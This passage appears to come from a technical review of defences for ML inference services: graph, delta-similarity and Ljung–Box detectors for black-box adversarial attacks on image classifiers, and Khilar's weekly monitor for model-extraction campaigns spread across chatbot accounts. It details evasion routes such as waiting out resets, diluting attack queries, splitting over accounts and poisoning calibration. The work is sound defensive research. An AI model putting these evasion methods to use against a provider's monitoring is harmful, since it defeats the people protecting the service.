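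On one ImageNet photograph, the adaptive version of NES succeeded after 3,075 queries against Blacklight and 2,839 against PIHA, and more than 97% of its queries went unflagged. Against QPA, it stopped without succeeding after 614 queries. None of these was similar enough to an earlier query to trigger an ordinary threshold, but the tree's score kept rising as the attack went on.

QPA did worst on small photographs, where adaptive versions of Square and QEBA succeeded 20% and 18% of the time. For some pictures, these attacks need fewer than ten queries, so they finish before the tree is large enough for the neural network to examine. Lowering the minimum size would allow earlier detection but cause more false alarms.

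The 4.08% figure probably overstates how well QPA would perform against an attacker who knew its design. OARS responded to QPA's decisions, but it was designed to defeat detectors that measure the similarity of individual queries, not to change the shape or size of the tree.

### Attackers who wait

As with Blacklight, an attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next daily reset. Li and colleagues estimate that an attack would then take 333 days. They divide the average attack length of 6,721 queries by the average of 20.2 queries that QPA needs to detect an attack.

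The attacks behind this average differ greatly. Without a defence, SurFree needed only 167 queries on average to fool the classifier of small photographs, and QPA took 45 queries to detect it, so the same calculation gives less than four days. NES on handwritten digits needed almost 50,000 queries, which would take more than six years. A provider that relied on the 333-day estimate would therefore be poorly protected against the most efficient attacks.

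The provider could make waiting for a reset less useful by keeping the highest-scoring trees after each one. This would take little storage, but the trees of customers who send repetitive queries would also keep growing.

### Are LSTMs weak against long attacks?

Li and colleagues considered recurrent networks, including LSTMs, before choosing a graph. They accept that these networks can capture patterns in a sequence, but call them "susceptible to long-running attacks" and therefore unsuitable. They cite two papers for this claim, but neither is about detecting attacks. Their experiments compared QPA only with Blacklight and PIHA, not with a recurrent network.

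In *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time*, Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) point out that many recurrent translation systems compress a whole text into a memory of fixed size, which becomes harder as the text gets longer. During training, the signal that connects two related words must also pass through every step between them. Their non-recurrent network avoids both problems. When predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, it had an error of 1.31 bits per character, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary stack of LSTMs and 1.34 for an improved LSTM. The improved LSTM's result suggests that better LSTM design can make up much of the difference.

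The other paper gives more reason for optimism about recurrent networks. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, agree that ordinary ones are hard to train on long sequences, but show that redesigned ones can perform as well as the best alternatives on a benchmark of such sequences. They replaced the usual memory update with a linear one,

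xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ,

where xₖ is the memory after step k, uₖ is the new input, and A and B are learned matrices. They gave A a diagonal form, so each entry of the memory fades at its own rate, like the single cell in the earlier worked example. Careful starting values and scaling then let the network learn connections across long distances. The memory still had a fixed size. The paper therefore supports the view that a standard LSTM may struggle with long campaigns, but not the view that every recurrent detector will.

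Still, a graph has an advantage when an attacker mixes in harmless queries. An LSTM updates the same few hundred numbers after every query, so harmless queries can gradually overwrite its record of an attack. In the worked example, a campaign with one attack query in ten could escape detection. QPA stores each picture's hashes separately, and an unrelated picture normally joins another group or stays alone. Fifty attack queries can therefore produce the same score whether 50 or 50,000 harmless ones arrive between them, as long as the attack's tree stays in memory. However, QPA's storage grows with every query until the reset.

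QPA loses everything at its daily reset, but an LSTM's state can last for months. An LSTM might therefore do better against an attacker who delays, sending 15 queries a day from the same account, while QPA might do better against one who dilutes an attack with ordinary traffic within a single day. Testing this would require giving an LSTM the same traffic and similarity measurements as QPA.

### When the queries are no longer similar

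QPA depends on an attack's queries being similar to each other. If their similarity fell below T, QPA would store them as separate points, each with a score of zero, and neither the filter nor the neural network would detect the attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might work this way. Such an attack would be difficult to design, because queries far from the current picture provide little information about the gradient there.

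QPA compares queries only by their hashes, so it can also fail to link two queries that a person would consider similar. Li and colleagues note that Blacklight's hashes are not very effective against Boundary and SurFree, and that QPA would benefit from better ones.

Model extraction is a more immediate gap, because a campaign that queries with varied natural images would form few sizeable trees. Synthetic queries made by altering earlier ones would form some trees, but Li and colleagues did not test QPA on extraction.

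The graph also leaves out the protected model's answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes Blacklight and PIHA as detectors that look for anomalies in the inputs, and QPA works the same way. QPA can detect that a customer is sending variations of one picture, but not whether those variations are getting closer to causing the model to make a mistake.

Independent tests of QPA are hard to find. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) cites it and proposes another defence against adaptive attacks. The successful attacks by Lee and colleagues and in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* were on Blacklight rather than QPA.

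Some intrusion detectors use a similar graph, linking the programs, files and network connections on a computer to trace how an attack developed. *MirGuard* (2025) aims to protect such detectors from attackers who manipulate the graph, and it cites earlier work on attacks that imitate normal activity. A harder test for QPA might therefore be an attack whose tree resembles that of a harmless but repetitive customer.

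## Using the order of queries and answers

Two recent detectors for image classifiers use the order of queries or answers to distinguish attackers, whose queries depend on earlier answers, from customers who send similar pictures. GWAD, the detector in *Mind the Gap*, measures how each query differs from the one before it. Lee and colleagues group similar queries and test whether the model's answers to them are related over time. Both detectors use short formulas to measure patterns that an LSTM would have to learn from examples.

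### The angle between one change and the next

GWAD looks at three consecutive queries at a time. If xᵢ is the current picture, written as a list of pixel values, the latest change is δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. GWAD compares this with the previous change by calculating

DS = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ × ‖δᵢ‖).

This number, the Delta Similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

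Suppose an attacker who is estimating a gradient sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where x is the current picture and each u is fresh random noise. The picture cancels out, which leaves the changes u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random noise patterns with thousands of values all have nearly the same length, L, and lie nearly at right angles to each other. The only large term in the product of the two changes is therefore −u₂ · u₂, or −L². Each change has a length of about √2 × L, so

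DS ≈ −L² / (√2 L × √2 L) = −0.5.

HSJA produces this value. NES sends its noise in pairs, x + u₁ followed by x − u₁, and the same calculation gives −1/√2, about −0.71. These values don't depend on the picture or the model under attack.

*Mind the Gap* derives a bound on how far two random noise patterns are from being at right angles. If each pattern has d values, each +1 or −1, the cosine of the angle between them has an absolute value of at least √(2 ln d / d) with probability at most 2/d. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so the absolute value is about 0.07 or more in at most one case in 1,536.

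Unrelated photographs also have an average DS of about −0.5, because the middle picture appears in both changes with opposite signs. The average for small photographs in the paper was −0.494. But large areas of a photograph are bright or dark together, so the values for photographs vary much more than those for noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. An attack's values cluster in narrow ranges. GWAD therefore has to examine many values at once, so it sorts the last 256 into a histogram with 201 bins. A small neural network classifies the histogram as harmless or as one of six attacks.

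The histogram does not record the order of its values, so GWAD uses order only within each group of three queries. The researchers trained its network without data from real customers, running the six attacks to produce the hostile histograms and sampling the harmless ones from bell curves. A provider therefore doesn't need to collect customers' pictures, but the training data includes no examples of harmless customers who send repetitive queries.

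### How well GWAD works

GWAD detected all six attacks at least 99.4% of the time, on both small photographs and ImageNet. It also detected QEBA and SurFree, two attacks it was not trained on, every time. Its largest advantage was on the Boundary Attack, where it scored 99.98%, compared with 24% for Blacklight and 38% for PIHA. The comparison somewhat favours GWAD, because it classifies a series of queries together, while the other two classify each query separately. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Blacklight caught 99% of SurFree's queries here, but only 9% in the tests of QPA.

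The researchers measured false alarms on several kinds of harmless pictures:

| Harmless traffic | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | – | 1.29% |
| Heads cut from successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

Using the changes between pictures instead of the pictures themselves helped a great deal with the car and the aircraft, but much less with the film frames. A fixed camera could be harder still, because if nothing moves, each frame is the same scene plus new sensor noise, which is the pattern x + u₁, x + u₂, x + u₃. The DS values would then gather near −0.5, as they do in HSJA. Video compression might blur this pattern. The results don't show whether this happens, because the cameras in these tests were moving or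 the film frames showed people.

GWAD needs little query history. With histograms of only 16 queries, it detected HSJA every time and a similar attack, Sign-Flip, 99.4% of the time. Longer histograms mainly helped it identify which attack was under way, raising its accuracy on Sign-Flip from 85% to 99.8%. The method also works without a neural network. A support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, identified the six attacks correctly between 84% and 100% of the time. An LSTM's long memory would therefore add almost nothing against attackers who make no effort to hide.

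Other traffic easily disrupts a measure based on three consecutive queries. GWAD's accuracy held up until harmless queries outnumbered attack queries by about 1.5 to 1, and fell to around 80% at two to one. At ten to one, in batches of ten attack queries and 100 harmless ones, it detected practically nothing. Only eight of every 110 groups of three then consist entirely of attack queries, so the spikes no longer stand out from the background. On a busy service, other customers' queries would have the same effect without any effort by the attacker.

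The researchers' remedy is a filter called the Screener. It reduces each picture to a 128-byte outline of its edges and passes the picture to GWAD only if the outline resembles one of the last 100. With this filter, GWAD again detected over 99% of attacks at ten to one. The Screener worked equally well with a record of 1,000 queries, but a service with thousands of active customers would need a much longer record or a separate one for each account. The Screener also reintroduces a comparison of pictures, which an adaptive attacker could target. Even without the Screener, GWAD held the adaptive attack OARS to a success rate of at most 5%, though OARS does not try to disguise changes.

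### Testing whether the answers are related

Lee and colleagues check similarity first and order second. Their first stage compares pictures in much the same way as Blacklight, with coarser rounding and some secret randomness, and sorts similar queries into groups. This grouping can be loose because a second stage examines each group before the system raises an alarm.

The second stage takes the class the model predicted for the group's first picture, such as "dog", and lists the probability of that class for every picture in the group. In an attack, this probability, called the soft label, should drift as the attacker builds on earlier answers. For harmless pictures, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without any pattern over time.

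To look for a pattern, the second stage uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series are related to earlier ones. MathWorld's *Ljung-Box Test* gives the statistic in a form equivalent to

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h.

Here n is the number of soft labels and h is the number of lags, or distances in time, that the test covers. The autocorrelation rₖ measures how closely each value follows the one k places earlier:

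rₖ = Σ (pₜ − p̄)(pₜ₋ₖ − p̄) / Σ (pₜ − p̄)²,

where pₜ is the soft label of query t, p̄ is the average soft label, and the upper sum starts at t = k + 1. If the values are unrelated, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated values would produce a Q at least this large. The system flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025.

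For example, suppose the probability of "dog" falls steadily over 15 queries, from 0.90 to 0.62 in steps of 0.02. Then r₁ is 0.8. With a single lag, Q is 15 × 17 × 0.64/14, or about 11.7, and the p-value is about 0.0006, so the system raises an alarm. If the same 15 values arrive in random order, r₁ averages about −0.07 and the test result is usually not significant. Blacklight's result for most of these pictures would be the same in either order.

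Lee and colleagues chose the p-value threshold using groups of 15 queries from the Square attack. A threshold of 0.01 caught 52% of the groups and 0.02 caught 98%. At 0.025, the test caught all of them and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless groups. They therefore require at least 15 queries before the second stage runs. At that length, many attacks are only narrowly detected, since more than a quarter of the attack groups had p-values between 0.015 and 0.025.

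The number of lags also matters with so few queries, and Lee and colleagues don't state how many they used. In *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, Hyndman (2014) ran the test on thousands of simulated series of pure noise to measure how often it raised false alarms. With 20 values per series, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended rate only up to about five lags. A provider copying this design should use few lags or measure the false alarm rate directly.

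### Results on mixed traffic

For the main test, Lee and colleagues mixed 5,000 varied photographs with 2,000 camera stills and inserted the first 50 queries of an attack. They did this for five attacks and compared their system with Blacklight, first at Blacklight's default settings and then with Blacklight tuned for overall accuracy. The table shows the averages.

| Detector | CIFAR10: true positive rate | CIFAR10: false positive rate | ImageNet: true positive rate | ImageNet: false positive rate |
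|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-stage system | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the two-stage system needed an average of 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with 45 on ImageNet.

In describing this test, the paper defines the true and false positive rates as the shares of flagged queries that do and don't belong to an attack. Those shares would have to add up to 1, but Blacklight's figures on CIFAR10 add up to 1.28. The usual definitions, which the paper gives elsewhere, fit the figures better. Camera stills made up 29% of the harmless pictures, so a detector that flagged nearly all of them and few other harmless pictures would have a false positive rate close to Blacklight's 0.31. Lee and colleagues confirm that most of Blacklight's false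 alarms came from the stills.

A rate of 0.06 is still high for a real service. On the usual definitions, it would mean about 420 false flags among 7,000 harmless pictures, compared with 50 correct flags, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher rate on ImageNet to photographs with similar backgrounds.

### Why most camera footage passes

A camera's frames are similar enough for the first stage to group them. The second stage then clears most of them, because the soft label of a nearly unchanged scene fluctuates slightly without a trend. The main test understates the difficulty of this, because Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills, which would remove any trend over time. They ran a fairer test with 100 sequences of 50 successive stills, and the system flagged none of them on either classifier. Blacklight's default version flagged all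 100 on one classifier and 96 on the other.

No false alarms in 100 sequences is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A camera that sends one frame a second produces 1,728 sequences a day at 50 frames each, so even a rate of 0.5% would mean about nine false alarms a day.

Some harmless footage also produces a trend in the model's answers. As a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, the model's confidence in the label "stop sign" should rise steadily. Fading daylight over a car park could steadily lower a model's confidence. The Ljung–Box test would flag both, because it detects whether answers are related over time, not whether they influenced the next query.

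### When only part of an attack is visible

Lee and colleagues consider attackers who mix in harmless queries or use several accounts. Their main test covers one form of mixing, in which 50 attack queries make up 0.7% of the traffic. They didn't test an attack with queries missing from the middle, or one split between accounts.

Missing queries would weaken the evidence if the correlation between answers fades quickly. Suppose neighbouring soft labels have a correlation of 0.8, which shrinks by the same factor with each further step. If only every fifth query is visible, neighbouring visible answers have a correlation of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With one lag and 15 queries, the test raises an alarm only if the correlation reaches about 0.53. A correlation of 0.33 would be enough only with about 44 visible queries. Missing queries would weaken the evidence of a slow, steady drift much less.

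A larger gap concerns the queries after the first 50. According to *Mind the Gap*, HSJA spends 96% of its queries estimating gradients. Within each batch of noisy copies, no query depends on the answers to the others, so the soft labels may show no pattern until the attacker takes a step. Lee and colleagues' test of harmless repetition supports this concern, since their system flagged none of 100 sequences of one picture with independent noise. The system did catch HSJA in the attack's first 50 queries, perhaps because HSJA opens with a search for the decision boundary, where each query depends on the last answer. A system that began monitoring halfway through an attack might do worse.

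The tests of adaptive attacks leave a similar gap. Lee and colleagues ran OARS only against the first stage, where it failed to produce an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. Their results don't show how well the soft-label test would detect an attacker who tried to disguise the drift in the answers.

### Counting answers near a decision boundary

A simpler method ignores order and counts how many of an account's queries fall near a decision boundary. A query counts as near the boundary if the probabilities of its two most likely classes are nearly equal, such as 0.48 for dog and 0.47 for wolf. The provider treats an account with many such queries as suspicious.

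Lee and colleagues object that this alarm may come too late, because an attacker whose pictures are near the boundary is close to success and could finish with another account. This seems right for attacks that start from a correctly classified picture and gradually lower the model's confidence. The objection applies less to the Boundary Attack and HSJA, which usually start from a picture the model already gets wrong and move it closer to the original. These attacks work near the boundary most of the time, so a count of pictures near the boundary could rise early.

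A camera pointed at an ambiguous object would also keep producing near-ties, so the count of near-ties is more useful as one feature among several than as a reason to close an account.

### Would an LSTM add anything?

Neither paper tested an LSTM, but one could combine the features used in these detectors, whose weaknesses are partly opposite. GWAD is sensitive to independent noise around one picture, whether it comes from an attacker or possibly from a camera's sensor. Lee and colleagues' second stage ignores such noise in both cases. To distinguish an attacker's noise from a camera's, a detector has to look beyond a single batch and check whether the next queries depend on the service's earlier answers.

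An LSTM with enough memory might learn to detect whether the answers to one batch of queries guide the next, if its input included both the changes between pictures and the soft labels. A formula might also work. The provider has the same pictures and answers as the attacker, so it could estimate the gradient from each batch and measure whether the next batch moved in that direction. For pictures from a camera, the gradient and the direction of movement should usually be unrelated. This would test for an attack more directly than any trend in the answers, but the provider would need to see enough of the batch.

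Research on computer logs gives a reason to test whether order helps at all. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) compares two versions of a transformer, another kind of neural network for sequences, trained with and without information about the order of log entries. On four standard datasets, their F1 scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. In three of the datasets, the labels mark individual entries as abnormal, so a detector can often succeed by recognising the entry itself. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2024) similarly found that, in six datasets, most anomalies had no direct connection with sequence and simple methods detected them well. High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that an LSTM's memory of earlier entries helps it detect anomalies.

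A similar experiment on an inference service would give four detectors the same accounts and the same underlying measurements:

1. An LSTM that receives each account's features in their true order.
2. An LSTM trained and tested on the same features after shuffling them within each account. Each DS value would still describe three queries that were originally consecutive.
3. An LSTM trained and tested on features calculated after shuffling the queries themselves, which removes all information about order.
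4. A simple classifier that combines GWAD's histogram, the Ljung–Box statistic and the count of near-ties.

If the LSTM did no better with the true order than with shuffled features, its long memory would not be improving detection. If it also did no better than the simple classifier, the provider could use that classifier instead of training and maintaining an LSTM. The comparison between true and shuffled order needs a separately trained LSTM for each, because one trained on ordered traffic might fail on shuffled traffic merely because it looks unfamiliar.

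The harmless accounts should include difficult cases such as still cameras, fading daylight and cars approaching signs, with the queries in their natural order. The attacks should include methods missing from training, diluted attacks, and stretches from the middle of a campaign. All four detectors should run at the same low false positive rate, which requires far more harmless traffic than either paper used for its repetitive cases. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than one harmless sequence in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 independent harmless sequences with no false alarms.

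## Finding one campaign spread over many accounts

An attacker can split a campaign over so many accounts that no single account looks unusual. A detector that reads one account at a time then has little to detect, however well it uses the order of the queries. If the accounts share payment cards or network addresses, the provider can link them and merge their records. Otherwise it has only the queries, and Khilar used real chatbot conversations to measure how much a provider can learn from them.

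### Why each account looks ordinary

Khilar measures how closely a set of queries gathers around particular subjects with a number S, the structure factor. It is about 1 for independent draws from normal traffic and higher for queries that crowd together. If an attacker deals out a campaign's queries at random among K accounts, each account has a structure factor of about

1 + (S − 1)/K.

A campaign with S = 11 spread over 50 accounts therefore has an S of only 1.2 in each account. Many real customers concentrate their queries more than that, because people have favourite subjects. Pooling the 50 accounts would restore S to 11, but the provider doesn't know which accounts to pool.

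One approach is to compare accounts in pairs. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how far each customer's pictures deviated from an image classifier's training data, and looked for customers whose pictures deviated in similar ways. It identified colluding customers with over 91% accuracy. But Khilar's analysis shows that the correlation between any two colluding accounts shrinks as a campaign adds accounts, so comparing pairs eventually stops working. In the example, the correlation is (S − 1)/K, or 0.2.

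Liu and colleagues go to the other extreme and test a whole batch of queries at once. They caught 94% of 1,500-query batches when a tenth of the queries belonged to an attack, and 59% when a twentieth did. Khilar's monitor falls between these approaches, searching the week's traffic for a group of accounts that are unusual together.

### From accounts to a suspicious group

The monitor works in five steps:

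1. It summarises each account's queries for the week. A ready-made neural network converts each query x into an embedding φ(x). For each of 300 random directions ω, the monitor represents the query as a small arrow, e^(−iω·φ(x)), whose angle depends on where the query lies along ω. It then adds up the account's arrows. Arrows from similar queries point the same way and give a long sum, while arrows from unrelated queries mostly cancel out.
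2. It compares each account with the previous four weeks of traffic by calculating y = Σ^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ)/√n. Here ρ is the account's list of sums, n is its number of queries, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the arrows in the earlier traffic. The list y describes how the account deviates from normal. Subjects that are always popular drop out.
3. It looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction. It multiplies the y lists of every pair of accounts, arranges the products in a table, and finds the table's leading eigenvector, which gives the most weight to accounts that deviate strongly together. The smallest set of accounts with half the weight becomes the suspicious group.
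4. It scores the group by calculating log S at a broad scale, which reflects shared subjects, minus log S at a fine scale, which reflects near-duplicates.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all the scores from past weeks.

A week with 1,000 accounts takes about half a second on one graphics processor.

Khilar designed the score in step 4 to recognise machine-generated training sets, whose makers usually remove duplicates. Two checks contradicted this explanation of why the score works. Adding exact repeats to a campaign lowered detection only from 79% to 73%, and questions written by people were easier to detect than generated ones. The monitor detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a subject ordinary customers seldom raise. Such a group may be extracting the model, but it may also belong to a company testing the model on a standard set of mathematics problems.

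### Direction and size

In step 3 of the two-scale test, the simplest version of the monitor, a single customer with a strong interest can outweigh a whole campaign.

Suppose 50 colluding accounts each deviate from normal traffic by 6 units in a shared direction and by 3 units in a direction unique to that account. The product of two colluders' lists is then 6², or 36, and the product of one colluder's list with itself is 6² + 3², or 45. The group's eigenvalue, which measures its strength in the table, is 45 + 49 × 36, or 1,809. A student who asks only about chemistry homework and deviates by 30 units has a strength of 30², or 900, so the monitor picks the colluders.

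If half of each colluder's queries are harmless, the shared deviation shrinks to 3 units. The group's strength falls to 18 + 49 × 9, or 459, and the monitor picks the chemistry student.

Khilar's improved version, hollowed selection, deletes each account's product with itself and divides each remaining product by the lengths of the two accounts' lists. This leaves the cosine of the angle between each pair of deviations. For the colluders, the cosine is 36/45 = 0.8 without the harmless queries and 9/18 = 0.5 with them, so the group's strength falls only from 39 to 25. The chemistry student's strength is zero, because nobody else deviates in that direction. Hollowed selection also subtracts the week's average deviation, so a news story that changes everyone's questions doesn't look like coordination.

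A third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 groups instead of one and keeps the highest score. It can find a campaign even when several harmless groups are more strongly coordinated.

### Testing on weeks that played no part in the design

Khilar developed the monitor on one million chat turns from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar used results from 24 test weeks to help choose the design, so those results are probably too favourable. Khilar therefore froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

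Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. That is about 33 per account, chosen to match the volume of ordinary users. The simple campaigns took their queries from MetaMathQA, a public collection of generated mathematics problems. Khilar ran every test with and without the campaign, and counted an alarm as a detection only if it did not also go off without the campaign.

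The alarm threshold is set using whole past weeks, each compared with the four weeks before it. Two simpler methods failed. One set the threshold from the earliest weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of later weeks, but produced them in 12%. The other mixed accounts from different weeks to imitate normal traffic, which broke up the harmless groups that cause false alarms.

Liu and colleagues' test also performed poorly on real weeks of traffic. Its false positive rate was 0.3% in their own experiments but 11.6% in Khilar's, where the target was 1%. This is probably because Liu and colleagues drew their harmless batches from the same collections as the reference traffic, whereas real customers change what they ask about from week to week.

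### The most coordinated customers set the limit

A campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users in the same week. A threshold low enough to catch a weaker campaign would also flag that group. Khilar's first result is an exact version of this for the extreme case where a harmless group behaves just like the campaign.

Let α be the highest false alarm rate the provider accepts, and let π be the probability that an ordinary week contains a harmless group whose queries follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign's. The power of any monitor, meaning the probability that it detects the campaign, is then at most

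α/π.

This is because the monitor can't distinguish the two groups, so it flags the harmless one just as often. These false alarms alone occur at a rate of π × power, which can't exceed α. For example, suppose customers run a benchmark that looks just like the campaign in one week out of five. With α = 1% and π = 20%, no monitor can detect the campaign more than 5% of the time. If such groups appear in fewer than 1% of weeks, the formula sets no limit.

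Under the formula, campaigns that forward real customers' requests are the hardest to detect. If the forwarded traffic has the same pattern as ordinary traffic, π is close to 1 and the monitor detects the campaign about as often as it raises a false alarm. Khilar did not simulate such a campaign. Forwarding could leave traces, such as several people's conversations mixed together in one account.

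A harmless group of accounts can hide a campaign even if it doesn't match the campaign. In a simulation with 100 accounts, Khilar added one harmless group of ten accounts that shared a narrow subject, and detection fell from 100% to zero. The harmless group had a structure factor of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the attacks.

Coordination among customers also changes over time. The strongest shared pattern was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled traffic during the development weeks, and 2.22 times as strong during the 17 later weeks. Khilar advises providers to measure coordination in their own logs before they rely on a monitor, because they cannot learn it from any public data.

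### What patience buys

A patient attacker makes each week's evidence weaker, but a provider can add up evidence from many weeks. Khilar's second result estimates how long this takes. Let D be the average evidence per week, defined as the average natural logarithm of how much more probable the week's traffic is with the campaign than without it. An ideal monitor needs about

ln(1/α)/D

weeks. With α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a campaign with D = 0.5 lasts about nine weeks before detection. If the attacker reduces D to 0.05, it lasts about 92 weeks. The attacker gains time, but remains detectable for as long as D stays above zero.

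An attacker can't have much of both time and stealth. If a share p of normal queries concern the subject the attacker wants, then in n queries the attacker can hide about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

extra queries on it. In Khilar's data p was 1.48%. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680 queries, of which about 291 would concern mathematics anyway. The formula allows only about 51 more. Because of the square root, four times as many queries would allow only twice as many extra ones.

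These calculations assume that the monitor is given the accounts to watch and a description of the campaign. It would then need only a handful of queries to detect a campaign in which half the queries are about mathematics. The real monitors missed such a campaign when its queries came from real users, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right accounts.

For real traffic, Khilar uses a conformal test martingale, a method that resembles repeated betting. The provider starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each week by a factor that depends on how the week's score ranks among past scores. If the traffic is harmless and stable, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the provider raises an alarm at that level. With 320 past scores, the highest possible factor is about 9.4. Two weeks at that factor bring the stake to only 88, so even an obvious campaign takes three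 weeks to detect. A week with a middling score multiplies the stake by about 0.64, which weakens the evidence from campaigns that appear only occasionally.

Raising an alarm whenever a single week's score is too high is faster, but false alarms accumulate. Khilar measured a false alarm rate of about 1.8% a week, which gives a 25% chance (1 − 0.982¹⁶) of at least one false alarm in 16 harmless weeks.

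### Results in the untouched weeks

The table shows how often each version of the monitor raised the alarm in the 17 later weeks.

| Traffic | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Simple campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign with half harmless queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of real users' questions, half on mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
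| Harmless benchmark test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark test from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. In the development weeks, monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. Pooling accounts therefore greatly improves detection, at least when the colluders are a sizeable share of the traffic.

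Adding harmless queries defeated two of the three monitors. The third, hollowed selection, still caught 50% to 57% of the diluted campaigns, depending on which queries the campaign used. It caught 89% with a different embedding network and 96% when it monitored all of a week's active accounts instead of a sample. These results fit the reason for using directions, which is that dilution changes them much less than it changes sizes.

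Hollowed selection also did better than the two-scale test when the attacker concentrated the most distinctive queries in five accounts. The two-scale test found those five but none of the other 45, so banning the accounts it flagged would have left most of the campaign running. Hollowed selection flagged about half of the other 45 because it gives every account the same weight, however distinctive the account is.

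The benchmark rows show how often the detector flags harmless tests, so a flagged group needs human review. Hollowed selection flags a test from three accounts less often, but only because it looks for patterns that many accounts share.

Seventeen weeks are also too few to establish a false alarm rate of 1%. The measured rates are based on only two or three weeks with any false alarms, and Khilar tells providers to expect about twice the intended rate.

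### A campaign that becomes part of normal traffic

The most serious weakness is that the monitor learns what is normal from recent traffic. If a campaign grows slowly during the weeks the provider uses for calibration, its early queries become part of the reference traffic and its early scores raise the alarm threshold. Security researchers call this calibration poisoning.

In the untouched weeks, slow growth over eight weeks cut hollowed selection's detection rate from 98% to 32%, the two-scale test's from 80% to 2%, and multi-outlier selection's from 89% to zero. A longer history gives little protection, because the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is the 99th percentile of past scores. In a history of less than 100 weeks, one contaminated week makes up more than 1% of the scores and can raise that threshold.

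Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own test by adding attack queries to its reference traffic. When 1% of the reference traffic came from the attack, the test caught 31% of batches in which one query in twenty was an attack, down from 60%. False alarms stayed at 1.1%, so a provider would have had no sign of the problem. When 5% came from the attack, the test caught almost none of those batches. Clean traffic now looked unusual, so the test also flagged 63% of harmless batches, which a provider would notice.

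Khilar's main countermeasure is to keep an old, frozen copy of the reference beside the current one and check how far the thresholds have moved. In the development weeks, this raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but also raised false alarms to 5.2%. The frozen copy is harder to poison, but it is also out of date, so harmless changes in what customers ask trigger false alarms. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from traffic the provider trusts and controlling what enters the reference later, but neither study tested a complete solution.

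### When colluders are rare

In the weekly tests, colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts, compared with 0.05% in the earlier example of a service with 100,000 accounts. To study smaller shares, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 and kept the campaign at 50 accounts.

The two-scale test detected every campaign when colluders were 20% of the population and none when they were 0.5%, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. The colluders' own score was above that threshold at every population size, so the monitor failed because it selected the wrong accounts in step 3.

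Multi-outlier selection largely solved this problem when thresholds were chosen in hindsight, finding at least 93% of simple campaigns. But a provider has to set its threshold in advance, and the best method for doing that gave false alarms 5% of the time instead of 1%. Khilar found no usable detector at colluder shares of 2.5% or below. A share of 2.5% is 50 times the share in the example of 100,000 accounts.

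Dividing a large service into smaller groups of accounts doesn't help either. When each group had one colluder, every detector failed in all 352 tests, because no group had two accounts that deviated together.

Other evidence, such as payment records, could make the search much easier by identifying some of the colluders. Starting with 15 known colluders out of 50, Khilar added the 50 accounts whose deviations best matched theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of all the colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000, though the test assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign. Comparing queries may therefore be more useful for extending a partial list of suspects than for starting one.

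### How much an undetected campaign learns

An undetected campaign does little harm if the attacker learns little from it. Khilar trained a small language model on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected, and tested it on 400 school mathematics problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training. Training on 3,000 queries and their answers from a simple campaign raised this by 10.4 percentage points.

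Making half the queries harmless reduced the gain to 7.6 points, because the harmless queries taught the model no mathematics. An attacker could therefore escape the two-scale test by giving up about a quarter of the gain. Campaigns that escaped all three monitors kept at most 42% of the gain, or 4.4 points. These campaigns needed questions that were both useful for training and indistinguishable from real users' questions, and such questions were in limited supply. Another small model rewrote mathematics problems to imitate the style of real users, but only 8% of its rewrites passed a classifier.

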